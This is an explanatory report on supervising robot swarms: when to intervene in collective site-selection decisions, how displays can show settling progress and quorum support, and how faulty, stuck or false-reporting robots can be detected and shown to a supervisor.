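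Each person did the task three times, once with accurate information about the sites, once with the best site missing from the map, and once with most or all of the site qualities wrong. The table shows how often the colony chose the best site in each set of 12 trials.

| Influence | Accurate information | Best site missing | Wrong qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (eight beacons) | 6 | 8 | 11 |
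| Low (one beacon) | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| One beacon, limited by software | 9 | 4 | 5 |

The colonies chose the best site in 60 percent of trials, compared with 34 percent in simulations without a supervisor. Low influence gave the best results when the information was accurate, and high influence when it was not. Ashcraft and colleagues observed that people with eight beacons explored more and checked what the map showed. When the information was accurate, there was little to check, and the extra beacons could interfere. Four of the 12 colonies with accurate information and eight beacons never reached a decision in the 16 minutes available, whereas all 12 did with one beacon. Placing beacons continually can keep a colony below the level of agreement it needs to decide.

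The evidence suggests, but does not establish, that the best level of influence depends on the information. The interaction between influence and information was statistically significant (p = .024), but no direct comparison of high and low influence under the same information was significant. Eight of the 36 pairwise comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about two if there were no real differences.

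Simulated supervisors were a misleading guide to how people would perform. A program that kept sending robots to the best site on its map almost never found the true best site when the map's site qualities were wrong, with either one beacon or eight. The software limit raised its success to 11 of 30 trials. People with eight beacons succeeded in 11 of 12 such trials because they did not simply trust the map, and the software limit mostly hindered them.

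Strong influence is still dangerous when a supervisor does not notice a mistake. In another simulation, the supervisor kept attracting robots to a site surrounded by traps. With a weak beacon, which affected only robots already exploring, the colony lost at most 21 percent of its robots. With a stronger one that also drew robots out of the hub, the colony lost at least 80 percent.

Supervisors would therefore benefit from seeing how reliable their information is. An interface could show the map's rating of a site beside the ratings that robots bring back. The supervisor would then have reason to send more scouts if the ratings disagree and to leave the colony alone if they agree.

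### What the display has to show

To time a command, the supervisor needs to know how fast the swarm is settling, how long it still needs, and how much a command would hurt performance now compared with later. The survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* suggests estimating neglect benevolence from the time since the last intervention, the accuracy of the swarm's direction, and its cohesion.

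The rate of settling can come from two readings of disagreement, D₁ and D₂, taken t seconds apart. If disagreement shrinks by the same proportion every second, its halving time is

h = t × ln 2 / ln(D₁/D₂)

and the time still needed to reach an acceptable level, D*, is

h × log₂(D₂/D*)

If disagreement falls from 40 to 28 degrees in 3 seconds, it is halving about every 5.8 seconds, and the swarm needs about 14 more seconds to reach 5 degrees. If the second reading had been 30 degrees, the estimate would have been 19 seconds. Because a small error can change the estimate this much, a display should use many readings and show a range.

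The time needed also depends on how a command spreads. In one of Sycara's examples, robots that explicitly passed on a leader's command adopted it in 20 rounds of communication, while robots that averaged their headings with a leader they didn't recognise took 4,000. The faster method tolerates errors less well because it lacks the averaging that lets robots correct one another's mistakes.

The computer can estimate the drawbacks of acting now by simulating the same command given at several different times. The display could then show how much disagreement each choice would make permanent and how much ground the swarm would fail to search in the meantime.

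When messages are delayed, these figures have to apply to the moment the command arrives. If messages take 10 seconds each way and disagreement halves every 5 seconds, then when the screen shows 80 degrees, only 5 degrees will remain by the time a command sent now reaches the swarm. The supervisor should send the command immediately, because waiting until the screen shows 5 degrees would take 20 seconds and remove less than 5 more degrees.

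### When a settling swarm is failing

All of this assumes that the swarm is settling into something useful. Crandall and colleagues tested their colony without a supervisor in ten environments. In two of them, about 70 percent of the robots committed to an inferior site and fewer than 10 percent to the best one, because a good site near the hub had attracted support before enough scouts could find a better one further away. A measure of disagreement would have shown steady progress, so a supervisor would have needed information about the sites to know to intervene.

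Disagreement between neighbours can also shrink because the swarm has split, as it did when the line of four robots lost its middle link. Disagreement across all the robots then levels off above zero, which is a sign of a split.

Even that measure fails if the diverging robots stop reporting. Once the ten northbound robots in the earlier flock are out of radio range, the polarization of the robots still reporting rises to 1. The display should therefore show how many robots each reading includes.

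Someone could also deliberately steer a swarm to settle on the wrong value. Carnegie Mellon University's summary of Nagavalli's doctoral thesis describes how changing only the timing of some robots' updates can alter the value the whole swarm agrees on.

A deadline keeps the supervisor from waiting indefinitely. If disagreement within the flock was forecast to be 20 degrees after 10 seconds but is 35, the supervisor should find out why. Repeated simulations can show how much variation is normal, so that the display raises an alert only when the swarm falls outside that range. The supervisor need not respond with a new command. Opening a view of individual robots does not disturb the swarm and may reveal a wall missing from the map.

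Some problems require a forceful command. Ashcraft and colleagues saw colonies remain split between two sites of similar quality, and people could not push them towards either one when the software limited their influence. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people steered a swarm through a shepherding robot. They performed better and had a lower workload when they gave the robot whole tasks than when they drove it directly, but they asked to be able to take over if the swarm split or scattered.

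Waiting is hardest to justify when robots are being lost. In tests by Crandall and colleagues, traps caught up to 40 percent of an unsupervised colony. Their proposed display would track when scouts were due back and warn the supervisor if many that left in the same direction failed to return. The supervisor should then steer scouts away from that direction immediately, even if the colony is still settling, because it can make up for a delayed decision later but cannot recover lost robots.

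## How can a supervisor follow a swarm's collective decision?

Whether a supervisor should intervene depends on how far a colony's decision has progressed. Roundtree and colleagues tested a summary display that showed this progress through four states. Uncommitted robots look for sites, favouring robots recruit others to a site, committed robots have stopped comparing sites, and executing robots are moving to the chosen site.

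A colony of 200 robots commits to a site when a quorum of 60 robots (30 percent) supports it. When 100 robots (50 percent) support the site, the colony starts to move, and the supervisor can no longer stop the move.

### How support builds up

*Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection* (Cody, Roundtree and Adams, 2020) describes the rules behind these numbers. Robots exchange opinions only inside the hub. As with honeybees, robots that support a site recruit uncommitted robots and inhibit supporters of rival sites, making those supporters uncommitted again. A robot may also abandon its own site after flying back to check it.

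In the simplest version of the model, the probability of recruitment to a site is the site's value, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by the share of robots that support it. In a swarm of 200 robots, a site with a value of 0.9 and 40 supporters has a recruitment probability of 0.9 × 40/200 = 0.18. A site therefore gains supporters faster when it has a higher value or already has more supporters.

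Each robot detects a quorum from its last 15 messages, not by counting to 60 supporters. All 15 must come from robots in the same state that support the same site. If the messages are independent, the probability of 15 in a row is about 21 percent when supporters of a site send 90 percent of the messages a robot receives, and less than 0.5 percent when they send 70 percent. Two colonies can each have 60 supporters for their leading site, yet one may be much closer to committing because its hub has fewer supporters of rival sites. The 30 percent mark on a display is therefore only a rough guide to what the robots will do.

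The supervisor has three commands.

- "Investigate" turns ten uncommitted robots, or 5 percent of the colony, into supporters of a chosen site. If no robots joined or left by themselves, six of these commands would produce a quorum and ten would start the move.
- "Abandon" makes a site's supporters in the hub uncommitted again, and the colony then ignores the site. One command is enough, and the supervisor can cancel it later.
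- "Decide" works only once a site has 30 percent support. It commits two robots, which commit others when they meet them, and the colony soon moves. The supervisor cannot take it back.

### When a quorum includes the supervisor's own push

Suppose 40 robots support a site and the supervisor gives the "investigate" command twice. The display now shows 60 supporters and a quorum, but the supervisor's commands added a third of those supporters.

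This makes the quorum weaker evidence that the site is good. Suppose the site was equally likely to be good or poor beforehand. Suppose also that, without help, 90 percent of good sites and 30 percent of poor ones would have 60 supporters by this time, while 95 percent of good sites and 60 percent of poor ones would have at least 40. If the site gained 60 supporters without help, it is 75 percent likely to be good. If we know only that the colony produced at least 40, it is 61 percent likely to be good.

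The push also affects later recruitment. Sixty supporters recruit 1.5 times as fast as 40, so some of the robots that join next also do so because of the supervisor. Robots checking the site correct a mistaken push only slowly. In the model, a robot's probability of giving up a site is inversely proportional to the site's value. Values in the experiments ranged from 0.7 to 1, so robots were only about 1.4 times as likely to give up the worst site as the best one.

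A push can still be justified when the supervisor has information the colony lacks. But in these experiments, participants learned the sites' values from the robots' reports, so by pushing they could count the same reports twice.

A display could separate the two kinds of support by drawing one bar in two colours, with the 20 assigned robots in one and the other 40 in the other. An assigned robot could change to the other colour once it had checked the site and still supported it. Both displays in these studies listed the supervisor's commands, but neither separated support in this way, so the supervisor had to work out how much of it came from those commands.

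### Correcting the preference for nearby sites

Participants could directly compare the reported values of near and distant sites, but the colony's original decision model did this poorly. As in the tests by Crandall and colleagues, nearby sites gained support before enough scouts had found better ones further away. Supporters of nearby sites also spent less time travelling and more time recruiting.

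Cody and colleagues made two changes to reduce the bias toward near sites. Supporters of a near site wait in the hub before recruiting, and supporters of a distant site recruit and inhibit more often. The second change multiplies a site's influence by the ratio of its distance to the nearest site's distance.

Suppose 40 robots support a site with a value of 0.7 at 150 metres, and 20 support a site with a value of 1 at 350 metres. In the original model, their recruitment probabilities are 0.14 and 0.10, so the worse site gains support faster. The new model multiplies the better site's probability by 350/150, raising it to 0.23, so that site can catch up.

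The researchers ran both models without a supervisor, then had 28 people supervise four colonies using the summary display. Each person used both models, and half started with the original. Everyone finished with a baseline in which robots searched for sites but did not recruit or inhibit one another, so only the supervisor could build up support.

| Measure | Original | Bias-reducing | Baseline |
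|---|---|---|---|
| Best site, hard decisions, unsupervised | 6.8% | 64.0% | – |
| Best site, hard decisions, supervised | 56.3% | 81.4% | 88.5% |
| Best site, easy decisions, unsupervised | 70.5% | 76.7% | – |
| Best site, easy decisions, supervised | 95.3% | 94.4% | 95.9% |
| Minutes per hard decision, unsupervised | 3.20 | 5.77 | – |
| Minutes per hard decision, supervised | 4.22 | 4.67 | 6.24 |
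| Commands per minute | 0.57 | 0.66 | 1.33 |
| Interventions per person | 4.8 | 2.2 | 5.0 |

*Human-Collective Collaborative Target Selection* (2021), the journal version, reports in its abstract that the bias-reducing model was 57 percent more accurate on difficult decisions without supervision and 25 percent more accurate with it. Both figures are percentage points; without supervision, the success rate rose from 7 to 64 percent.

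On hard decisions, where the best site was far from the hub, changing the model helped more than adding a supervisor. The bias-reducing colonies did better alone (64 percent) than the original colonies with a supervisor (56 percent). Supervisors improved both models. They slowed the original colonies down on hard decisions, which gave distant sites time to gain support, and sped up the bias-reducing ones.

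The original model also depended more on what the supervisor did. On hard decisions, participants who gave more commands were more successful with the original model (a correlation of 0.58), but there was no such relationship with the bias-reducing model. Participants also intervened less than half as often with the bias-reducing model. An intervention meant abandoning a site that at least 10 percent of the colony already supported. A colony using the bias-reducing model would be safer for a busy supervisor.

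Participants also answered more questions about the swarm's future correctly with the bias-reducing model, getting 90 percent right compared with 79 percent for the original and 77 percent for the baseline. Cody and colleagues suggest that the original model changed too fast for people to keep up, while the baseline kept them busy giving commands.

The baseline's high accuracy shows that people could find the best site without help from the colony's decision process. But they needed twice as many commands and more than a minute longer per decision. They had also already practised on the other two models.

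### Two models on two displays

Roundtree and colleagues then combined these results with those from the display that drew every robot.

| Measure | Bias-reducing, every robot | Bias-reducing, summary | Baseline, every robot | Baseline, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best site chosen | 75.0% | 88.4% | 75.3% | 92.9% |
| Best site, hard decisions | 66.2% | 81.4% | 60.6% | 88.5% |
| Minutes per decision | 4.32 | 3.97 | 5.67 | 5.32 |
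| All questions correct | 65.3% | 89.9% | 68.2% | 87.2% |
| Projection questions correct | 65.5% | 89.9% | 52.4% | 76.8% |
| Overall workload | 62.1 | 57.1 | 60.4 | 50.6 |
| "Investigate" commands per decision | 2.1 | 1.8 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Abandoned sites that were the best available | 32.4% | 43.6% | 18.6% | 21.0% |

No combination was best on every measure. The bias-reducing model with the summary display was fastest and easiest to predict. The baseline with the summary display was the most accurate and had the lowest workload. Participants were least likely to abandon the best site when they used the baseline and saw every robot.

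The choice of display still matters, since the summary display kept its advantage in accuracy, speed and questions answered when participants used the baseline model. The choice of model was more of a trade-off. The bias-reducing model shortened each decision by over a minute and required far fewer commands, but it may have reduced accuracy somewhat.

That disadvantage is uncertain. Roundtree and colleagues found the gap between 88.4 and 92.9 percent with the summary display statistically significant, but Cody and colleagues, whose test adjusted for comparisons among several models, did not. Practice could also explain the gap, because everyone used the baseline last. It is also still unclear whether both display groups answered the same questions. For the people who used the summary display, Cody and colleagues report four perception and five comprehension questions, while Roundtree and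 colleagues report five perception and four comprehension questions.

Participants' rankings of the models are even less reliable. All 28 people in the summary group reportedly ranked the baseline third for responsiveness, and the other two models split first and second place evenly. These rankings match the order in which participants used the models, so they may reflect trial order rather than opinion. Cody and colleagues also read the rankings in the opposite direction from Roundtree and colleagues. Cody and colleagues report the baseline as the least responsive and the easiest to understand, while Roundtree and colleagues report it as the most responsive and harder to understand than the bias-reducing model.

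### Mistaken, repeated and late commands

The most serious error was abandoning the best available site. Roundtree and colleagues suggest that participants may have been overloaded, or that the icons' brightness did not distinguish the sites' values clearly enough. Some participants also confused the sites' numbers with the colonies' Roman numerals.

Noise in the early ratings is another possible cause. The display showed a site's value as soon as two robots supported it, and each robot's rating had a 10 percent error. If that error is a standard deviation, a site with a value of 0.9 would look better than one with a value of 1 about 15 percent of the time with two ratings of each, and almost never with 20. A display could therefore show how many robots have rated each site, and warn a supervisor who tries to abandon a site with only two or three ratings.

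Repeating the "abandon" command was a less harmful error, because the repeat has no further effect. Repeats made up 1 to 3 percent of cases with the bias-reducing model and about 7 percent with the baseline. On hard decisions, the baseline figure rose to 11 percent with the summary display and 13 percent with the display of every robot.

Roundtree and colleagues offer an explanation, which they did not test. When a hub moved, a few robots sometimes got lost and stayed behind. The "abandon" message reached only robots inside the hub, so the lost ones never received it and could go on supporting the site. The supervisor saw support above zero and may have concluded that the command had failed. This explanation does not account for the difference between the models, since hubs moved in both.

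The status lights may have contributed. Green meant that a command was in progress and red meant that it was complete, but the light for "abandon" stayed green for as long as the colony ignored the site. A supervisor could easily have thought that the command had not finished.

Roundtree and colleagues recommend showing zero support as soon as the supervisor abandons a site, along with the number of lost robots. But a zero would be false while robots still supported the site. A more accurate message would be "abandoned, 6 robots not yet reached". The display could also show whether the delay was normal. The robots flew at 60 kilometres per hour, so a round trip to a site 350 metres away took 42 seconds. It is therefore normal for some support to remain for the first minute or so. Robots that have not returned after several minutes are probably lost.

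The "decide" command raises a separate problem of timing. With the bias-reducing model, participants issued the command an average of 39 seconds after the colony committed if they used the summary display, and 41 seconds if they saw every robot. With the baseline model, the delays were 34 and 36 seconds, respectively. The delay differed significantly between models but not between displays.

A delay of 39 seconds is about a sixth of the average decision time with the summary display. Some of that delay may have been useful, because a supervisor can use it to check that the leading site is the right one. Waiting also did less harm with the bias-reducing model, because the colony could continue to 100 supporters by itself. With this model, participants gave a "decide" command in only about half of decisions with the summary display and in fewer than two-fifths with the other display. The average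 delay excludes decisions without a command, including any in which the supervisor meant to give one but the colony decided first.

### Showing progress towards a decision

The simplest measure of progress is the share of robots that support the leading site. The later icon by Bhagat Smith and colleagues shows this share as a bar that fills up. But colonies with the same share can be in very different situations. In the example below, three colonies each have 200 robots, 50 of which support site 1. The figures in brackets are from 30 seconds earlier.

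| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colony A | 50 (35) | 10 (12) | 140 (153) |
| Colony B | 50 (49) | 48 (48) | 102 (103) |
| Colony C | 50 (58) | 45 (25) | 105 (117) |

A bar showing support for site 1 would be equally full for colonies A, B and C. At its current rate, colony A will reach a quorum in 20 seconds, and the supervisor can leave it alone. Colony B is close to deadlock, in which support for each site stops the other from gaining. In colony C, site 2 is gaining so fast that it will have a quorum in about 23 seconds, even though the colony looks as if it is about to choose site 1. If site 1 is better, the supervisor has to act now. A display therefore needs to show at least the two leading sites and whether support for each is rising or falling.

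The rate of change is harder to measure than the share of supporters. The supervisor receives only estimates, because the hub cannot receive data from robots that are away. If an estimate of 50 supporters comes from 50 randomly chosen robots, its standard error is about 11 robots. Even colony A's gain of 15 could then be due to chance, so the display should base the trend on many readings and show no trend until it is clear.

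Deadlock also takes time to recognise. A display could report a deadlock if no site's support has changed by more than the normal error for two minutes, which is long enough for nearly three round trips to a site 350 metres away. The supervisor could end colony B's deadlock with a single "investigate" command, which would bring either site's support to 60 or just under. If both sites are good, the choice between them matters little.

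A stalled colony may be working as intended. Cody and colleagues note that the model behind their colonies delays a decision when all the options are poor, which gives scouts time to find something better. The display should therefore show each leading site's value beside its number of supporters. If two sites have 50 and 48 supporters, the supervisor should push the colony to choose when both are excellent, but wait or encourage more exploration when both are poor.

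The time a colony has spent deciding is a poor guide to whether its decision is good. In unsupervised trials with the original model, longer decisions were more often right when the best site was far away (a correlation of 0.44) and more often wrong when it was near (−0.37). A quick quorum for a nearby site could mean that the site is excellent or merely that it is close. Cody and colleagues suggest drawing arrows or streams from the hub to the sites robots favour, so that supervisors can see if the robots prefer nearby ones.

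An estimated time to quorum would help with the delay before "decide", since the supervisor could check the site in advance. The estimate depends on how support grows. If support has risen from 20 to 30 robots in 30 seconds, reaching a quorum of 60 would take another 90 seconds at the same number of robots per second, or 51 seconds at the same percentage growth. Recruitment speeds up as supporters increase but slows as uncommitted robots run out, so the display could show a range of 50 to 90 seconds and update it as new readings arrive.

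With several colonies, the supervisor also has to compare their progress. In these experiments, two colonies could favour the same site, but only the first to arrive could settle there, and the other had to go back. If colony I had 80 supporters for a site and colony II had 65, the site's icon on the summary display showed only the 80, and the supervisor had to open a window to see the 65. A second mark on the icon for colony II would give the supervisor time to redirect it before it reached 100 supporters and began a wasted journey.

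## How can faulty or stuck robots be found and shown?

Swarms have a reputation for tolerating faults because the other robots carry on when one stops. In a swarm of hundreds or thousands, some failures are inevitable. *One bad apple can spoil a robot swarm* (2018), a news article from the Saudi university KAUST, lists outside interference, collisions, faulty components, software bugs and broken communication links among the causes. The harm a failure does depends on what the robot can still do afterwards.

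### How one stuck robot can anchor a swarm

*On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Bjerknes and Winfield, 2013) describes ten small wheeled robots that travelled together to an infrared beacon. Each robot avoided close neighbours, but turned back towards the others if it had avoided nothing for 2.5 seconds. It estimated the others' positions from their infrared flashes. A robot could sense the beacon's light but not its direction. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade, and this difference moved the group towards the beacon. The effect needs at least five robots.

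A robot without power neither moves nor flashes, so the others steer around it like any obstacle. A robot that has lost only its motors keeps flashing, so its neighbours treat it as part of the group and keep turning back to it. The swarm escapes only when its drift towards the beacon overcomes this attraction.

| Failure | Average time to leave the failed robots behind |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with no slowing effect | 328 s |
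| One robot without power | 387 s |
| Two robots without power | 453 s |
| One robot without motors | 879 s |
| Two robots without motors | 1,279 s |

The swarm took 59 seconds longer with one dead robot, which is well within the variation between runs. With two motorless robots, it reached the beacon in only six of ten runs, and up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones.

Adding robots makes this problem worse. A larger swarm moves more slowly and has further to go before all of it is clear, so Bjerknes and Winfield estimate that escape takes about 88 seconds per robot. They assume that a robot runs for eight hours on average before failing, and that the swarm can tolerate failures in up to a tenth of its robots during one escape. Twenty robots need 29 minutes to escape, with 1.2 failures expected and two tolerable. Forty robots need 59 minutes, with 4.6 failures expected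 and only four tolerable, and the estimated reliability drops from 0.9 to 0.5. These figures are uncertain because they are extrapolated from ten robots, but the expected number of failures during an escape grows roughly with the square of the swarm's size, faster than the number it can tolerate, which grows in proportion to its size.

A stuck robot does less harm once the swarm has finished moving. In simulations in *Modelling and Control of Spatial Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), agents that froze after the swarm had formed a lattice did not affect the lattice's quality. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) reports that a swarm kept moving through a narrow corridor after losing several robots. But it treats failed robots as unavailable, which is the milder kind of failure, and it presents the tests as representative examples, not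 a worst-case guarantee.

How much a fault harms the swarm also depends on the task. A worked example in *Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) simulates 25 robots that have to deliver items in a fixed order. The swarm tolerated three robots that could not communicate and two that could not pick up items, but not even one that could not deliver its item, because every later item had to wait.

A display can easily mark robots that have stopped reporting, but in the beacon task those robots would be nearly harmless. The robot holding the swarm back would still be sending normal messages.

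### How robots can find the odd one out

Robots can detect a dead neighbour when it stops signalling. *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms* describes a system in which robots flash lights in time with one another, as some fireflies do, and notice when a neighbour misses its flashes. A robot with broken motors could still flash on time, so finding it requires watching how it behaves.

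In *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms* (Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis, 2017), each robot makes six yes-or-no checks on every robot it can sense within a metre.

1. Has it had a neighbour within 15 centimetres for most of the last ten seconds?
2. Has it had one between 15 and 30 centimetres away for most of that time?
3. Has it covered more than 15 percent of the distance possible at top speed?
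4. Does it change direction while moving more than 5 percent of the time?
5. Does it do so when other robots are near?
6. Does it do so when none are near?

The answers form one of 64 possible patterns. Robots that have observed the same neighbour exchange their answers and take the majority for each question, which reduces errors from noisy sensors.

Each robot then uses a model of the immune system to judge which patterns are normal. In the model, one population of cells attacks a pattern and another suppresses the attack. The suppressing cells dominate if many neighbours show the pattern, and the attacking cells dominate if few do. If 19 robots in a flock are moving and one is not, the stationary robot's pattern is rare and the others classify it as abnormal. Nobody has to define normal behaviour in advance, so the method can adapt when the swarm changes task.

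To avoid reacting to brief oddities, a robot suspects a neighbour only if most of its verdicts on that neighbour over nine seconds were "abnormal". The robots then vote for one second. Once a robot has received more than five votes about a neighbour, it records the majority verdict and passes it on.

Tarapore and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated robots, one of them faulty, with 20 ten-minute runs for each combination of task and fault. In four simple tasks, such as flocking and dispersing, the swarm identified the faulty robot 89 percent of the time if its motors had failed or its proximity sensors gave maximum or random readings. It did so 55 percent of the time if the proximity sensors detected nothing, and 32 percent if the sensor for locating other robots gave wrong distances and directions. In a foraging task, the swarm identified the robot with the faulty locating sensor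 1 percent of the time and averaged 84 percent for the other faults. When all the robots were healthy, the swarm left them unflagged 97 to 99 percent of the time.

The missed faults often had no visible effect. Foraging robots did not use the locating sensor while exploring or returning to the nest, so a robot with a broken one behaved normally. In a flock, neighbours moved out of the way of a robot that could not detect them. Such a fault may do no harm until the task changes. Tarapore and colleagues suggest that a robot could find hidden faults by comparing its own account of its behaviour with its neighbours' accounts.

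The method has also worked outside simulation. *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots* (Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen, 2019) reports reliable detection on seven robots in three tasks, even when the swarm's behaviour changed during operation.

Tarapore and colleagues chose their six features by hand. Lee, Milner and Hauert, in *A Data-Driven Method for Metric Extraction to Detect Faults in Robot Swarms*, instead use data to find measures that separate faulty robots from normal ones. They compare the values of each measure in the two groups with a statistical test and score the difference from 0 to 1. Lee and Hauert (2023), in *Towards Fault Mitigation in a Robot Swarm Using Neuroevolution*, give the scores for robots that carry boxes in a warehouse, including these:

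| Fault | Speed | Boxes delivered | Objects in sensor range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot move | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Moves at 10% of top speed | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Moves at 50% of top speed | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Cannot lift boxes | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Cannot put boxes down | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Cameras have failed | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

These scores show that no single measure reveals every fault. A supervisor who watched only speed would miss robots that drive around normally but never lift a box. Robots moving at half speed are hard to detect with any of the measures. The scores don't measure how many faulty robots a detector would catch or how many healthy ones it would flag.

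### When the odd robot is the healthy one

Comparing each robot with its neighbours works only if most of them are healthy. If dust clogs the left wheels of 12 robots in a group of 20, those 12 will drive in circles. Circling is then the common pattern, and the detector could flag the eight robots that still drive straight.

O'Keeffe (2025), in *Detecting and diagnosing faults in autonomous robot swarms*, notes that all robots wear, but at different rates. If nobody repairs the worn robots, the swarm's normal behaviour deteriorates and further faults become harder to detect. His method records short stretches of behaviour and can also store patterns already known to be faulty, so it does not judge faults solely by how most robots currently behave. In simulations with up to 20 robots, it kept foraging swarms at 70 to 97 percent of their performance in perfect conditions, and in most cases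 no robot failed in the field. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) also found that dealing with faults before they hindered the swarm worked at least as well as reacting to them in almost all cases tested.

A detector can also compare a robot with a simulation of how it should behave. This could reveal a fault that all the robots share, but it requires an accurate model of the task. Carminati, Azzalini and colleagues (2024), in *A Distributed Approach for Fault Detection in Swarms of Robots*, use machine-learning classifiers and report good performance in simulation whatever the proportion of faulty robots.

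Too many faults at once can still overwhelm a detector. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) tested its method on a formation of 200 simulated robots with faults that came and went. The method worked almost perfectly when the fault probability was 0.1. When the probability rose to 0.35 for 20 seconds, the method detected a larger share of the faults, but so many more occurred that undetected faults still accumulated and the formation's errors grew faster.

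Rare behaviour can also be healthy or useful. In the flocking runs by Tarapore and colleagues, a few healthy robots started far from the rest and wandered for 40 to 120 seconds before finding the flock, and the swarm flagged them because they were behaving differently. Rare roles don't always cause false alarms, though. Foraging robots spent only about 8 percent of their time signalling or collecting resources, and the swarm wrongly flagged healthy robots 2 percent of the time. Even if every wrong flag fell on a robot in one of those roles, such robots were not flagged about three-quarters of the time.

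An alert should specify what is unusual about the robot. "No neighbours for 60 seconds" is more useful than "robot 7 abnormal" because it lets a supervisor check whether the robot is still looking for the flock.

### How many alarms are real?

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose 4 of 200 robots are faulty, and a detector catches 95 percent of faults but wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy robots. On average, it flags 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 faulty robots and 0.05 × 196 = 9.8 healthy ones, so only about 28 percent of its alarms are real.

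| Faulty robots, of 200 | Healthy robots wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 3.8 | 9.8 | 28% |
| 4 | 1% | 3.8 | 2.0 | 66% |
| 40 | 5% | 38 | 8 | 83% |

Alarms from the same detector are right 28 percent of the time in one swarm and 83 percent in another, so a supervisor needs to know roughly how common faults are to judge how much to trust them.

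Repeated checks can help if the detector flags a robot only after two positive results. If errors in the two checks are independent, it flags 3.6 faulty robots and 0.5 healthy ones on average, so 88 percent of the alarms are real. But errors often persist. For example, a healthy robot that needs a minute to find the flock will look just as odd ten seconds later. If a single positive check is enough to raise an alarm and errors are independent, checking every ten seconds produces 588 false alarms in a ten-minute mission.

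Tarapore and colleagues report the share of time that robots were flagged, which can be used to estimate how many of the robots flagged at a given moment are faulty. The share was 89 percent for robots with the easier faults and 2 percent for healthy robots. If a swarm of 200 with four faulty robots matched these figures, about 3.6 faulty and 3.9 healthy robots would be flagged at any moment, so roughly half the flags would be right.

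### Robots that send false data

A robot that sends false data can mislead its neighbours as well as the supervisor. In the line of four robots that average their headings, suppose robots 1 to 3 start at 0 degrees while robot 4 has a broken compass and always reports 90. After three rounds, the first three robots are at 5, 17 and 47 degrees. After 40 rounds, robot 1 is at 86. A display of agreement would show the swarm as well settled, although all the healthy robots had moved close to the faulty reading.

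Robot 4 stands out only at the start, so a display should keep a record of early disagreement. It could also compare a robot's reported heading with the direction of movement its neighbours detect.

The six-question detector only partly guards against false data. Its last three questions use turning data that the observed robot reports about itself. Observers multiply this data by the distance they have seen the robot travel, so a stuck robot cannot pass for one that is moving and turning. But a moving robot could hide its turns by reporting that it was driving straight. Voting limits the effect of a single robot that votes falsely, because each robot has one vote and a verdict needs more than five.

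Some false reports do little damage. In the delivery simulation with 25 robots, the swarm tolerated two robots that always claimed to be in the delivery area. Lee and Hauert plan to study robots that send incorrect messages or flood the others with messages in tasks where four robots must lift a box together. Such faults could matter more there because the team must agree before lifting or lowering the box.

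### What people notice without help

In an online experiment, participants watched 21 30-second simulations of flocking robots in which the proportion of degraded robots varied. This proportion affected whether participants detected the degradation, how accurately they estimated it and how confident they were. Walker's participants could still identify a swarm's behaviour when most of its robots moved at random, so a familiar pattern is poor evidence that all the robots are working.

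After detecting a problem, a supervisor may still need to find its cause. Bullock, Noyes and colleagues, in *Detecting and classifying degradation in robotic swarms*, asked people to detect degraded behaviour in a simulated search-and-rescue task and judge whether faulty or malicious robots were responsible. Participants' accuracy depended on the kind of degradation. The cause matters because a supervisor may be able to ignore a broken robot, but a malicious one may have misled its neighbours, making their reports suspect too.

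Seeing faulty robots may also change how much people rely on the healthy ones. *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions* (Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues, 2021) and *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2024) study how degradation affects trust.

### How to show a suspected fault

Colour is the simplest way to mark suspected faulty robots on a display of individual robots. With the detector in the first row of the table, the display would show about 14 of 200 robots in red, and ten of those 14 would be healthy. A display should therefore distinguish suspected faults from confirmed ones, for instance with a red outline that fills in as evidence accumulates. It could also show how long each robot has been flagged.

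Filtering hides the unflagged robots, so the supervisor has far fewer to search. But the supervisor also needs to see whether a stationary robot is holding others back, and the filter may hide those others because they are healthy. A filter should keep the robots near each flagged robot visible.

When there are too many suspect robots to check, it helps to rank them by their likely effect on the mission. A simple score is the probability of a fault multiplied by the delay it would cause. In the beacon experiment, a motorless robot added 551 seconds and a dead one added 59. A robot with a 28 percent chance of being motorless therefore scores 154 seconds, while one that is certainly dead scores 59. Sorting by certainty alone would put the dead robot first. The delays would be different for another task, and in the delivery simulation a robot that could not deliver the next item should be ranked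 first.

Group-level alerts replace many separate warnings with one. The detector from the example flags about ten robots even when all 200 are healthy, with a standard deviation of about three. An alert that appears when more than 20 flags are active would therefore rarely be false. It would reliably catch a problem affecting 40 robots, which would produce about 46 flags. Four faulty robots would produce only about 14 flags, so the alert would almost always miss them. Group alerts are useful for dust, wind and other causes that affect many robots at once, but the supervisor still needs a ranked list to find a single anchor.

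The display should also account for recent changes. When Tarapore and colleagues removed the resources from the foraging area, wrong flags rose to 3 percent while the robots adjusted. That rate is still low, but in a swarm of 200 it means about six healthy robots are wrongly flagged. A display could mark flags that appear just after a change of task as provisional.

Noticing more faults doesn't necessarily lead to better interventions, and the evidence on whether highlighting improves interventions is indirect. In *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, 32 people supervised drones that recommended whether to collect possible targets. Changing the reliability of the recommendations changed participants' trust and their responses, and trust helped explain the effect of reliability on responses. Frequent false fault alarms could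 similarly lead supervisors to ignore real ones, though the study tested recommendations about targets, not warnings about robots.

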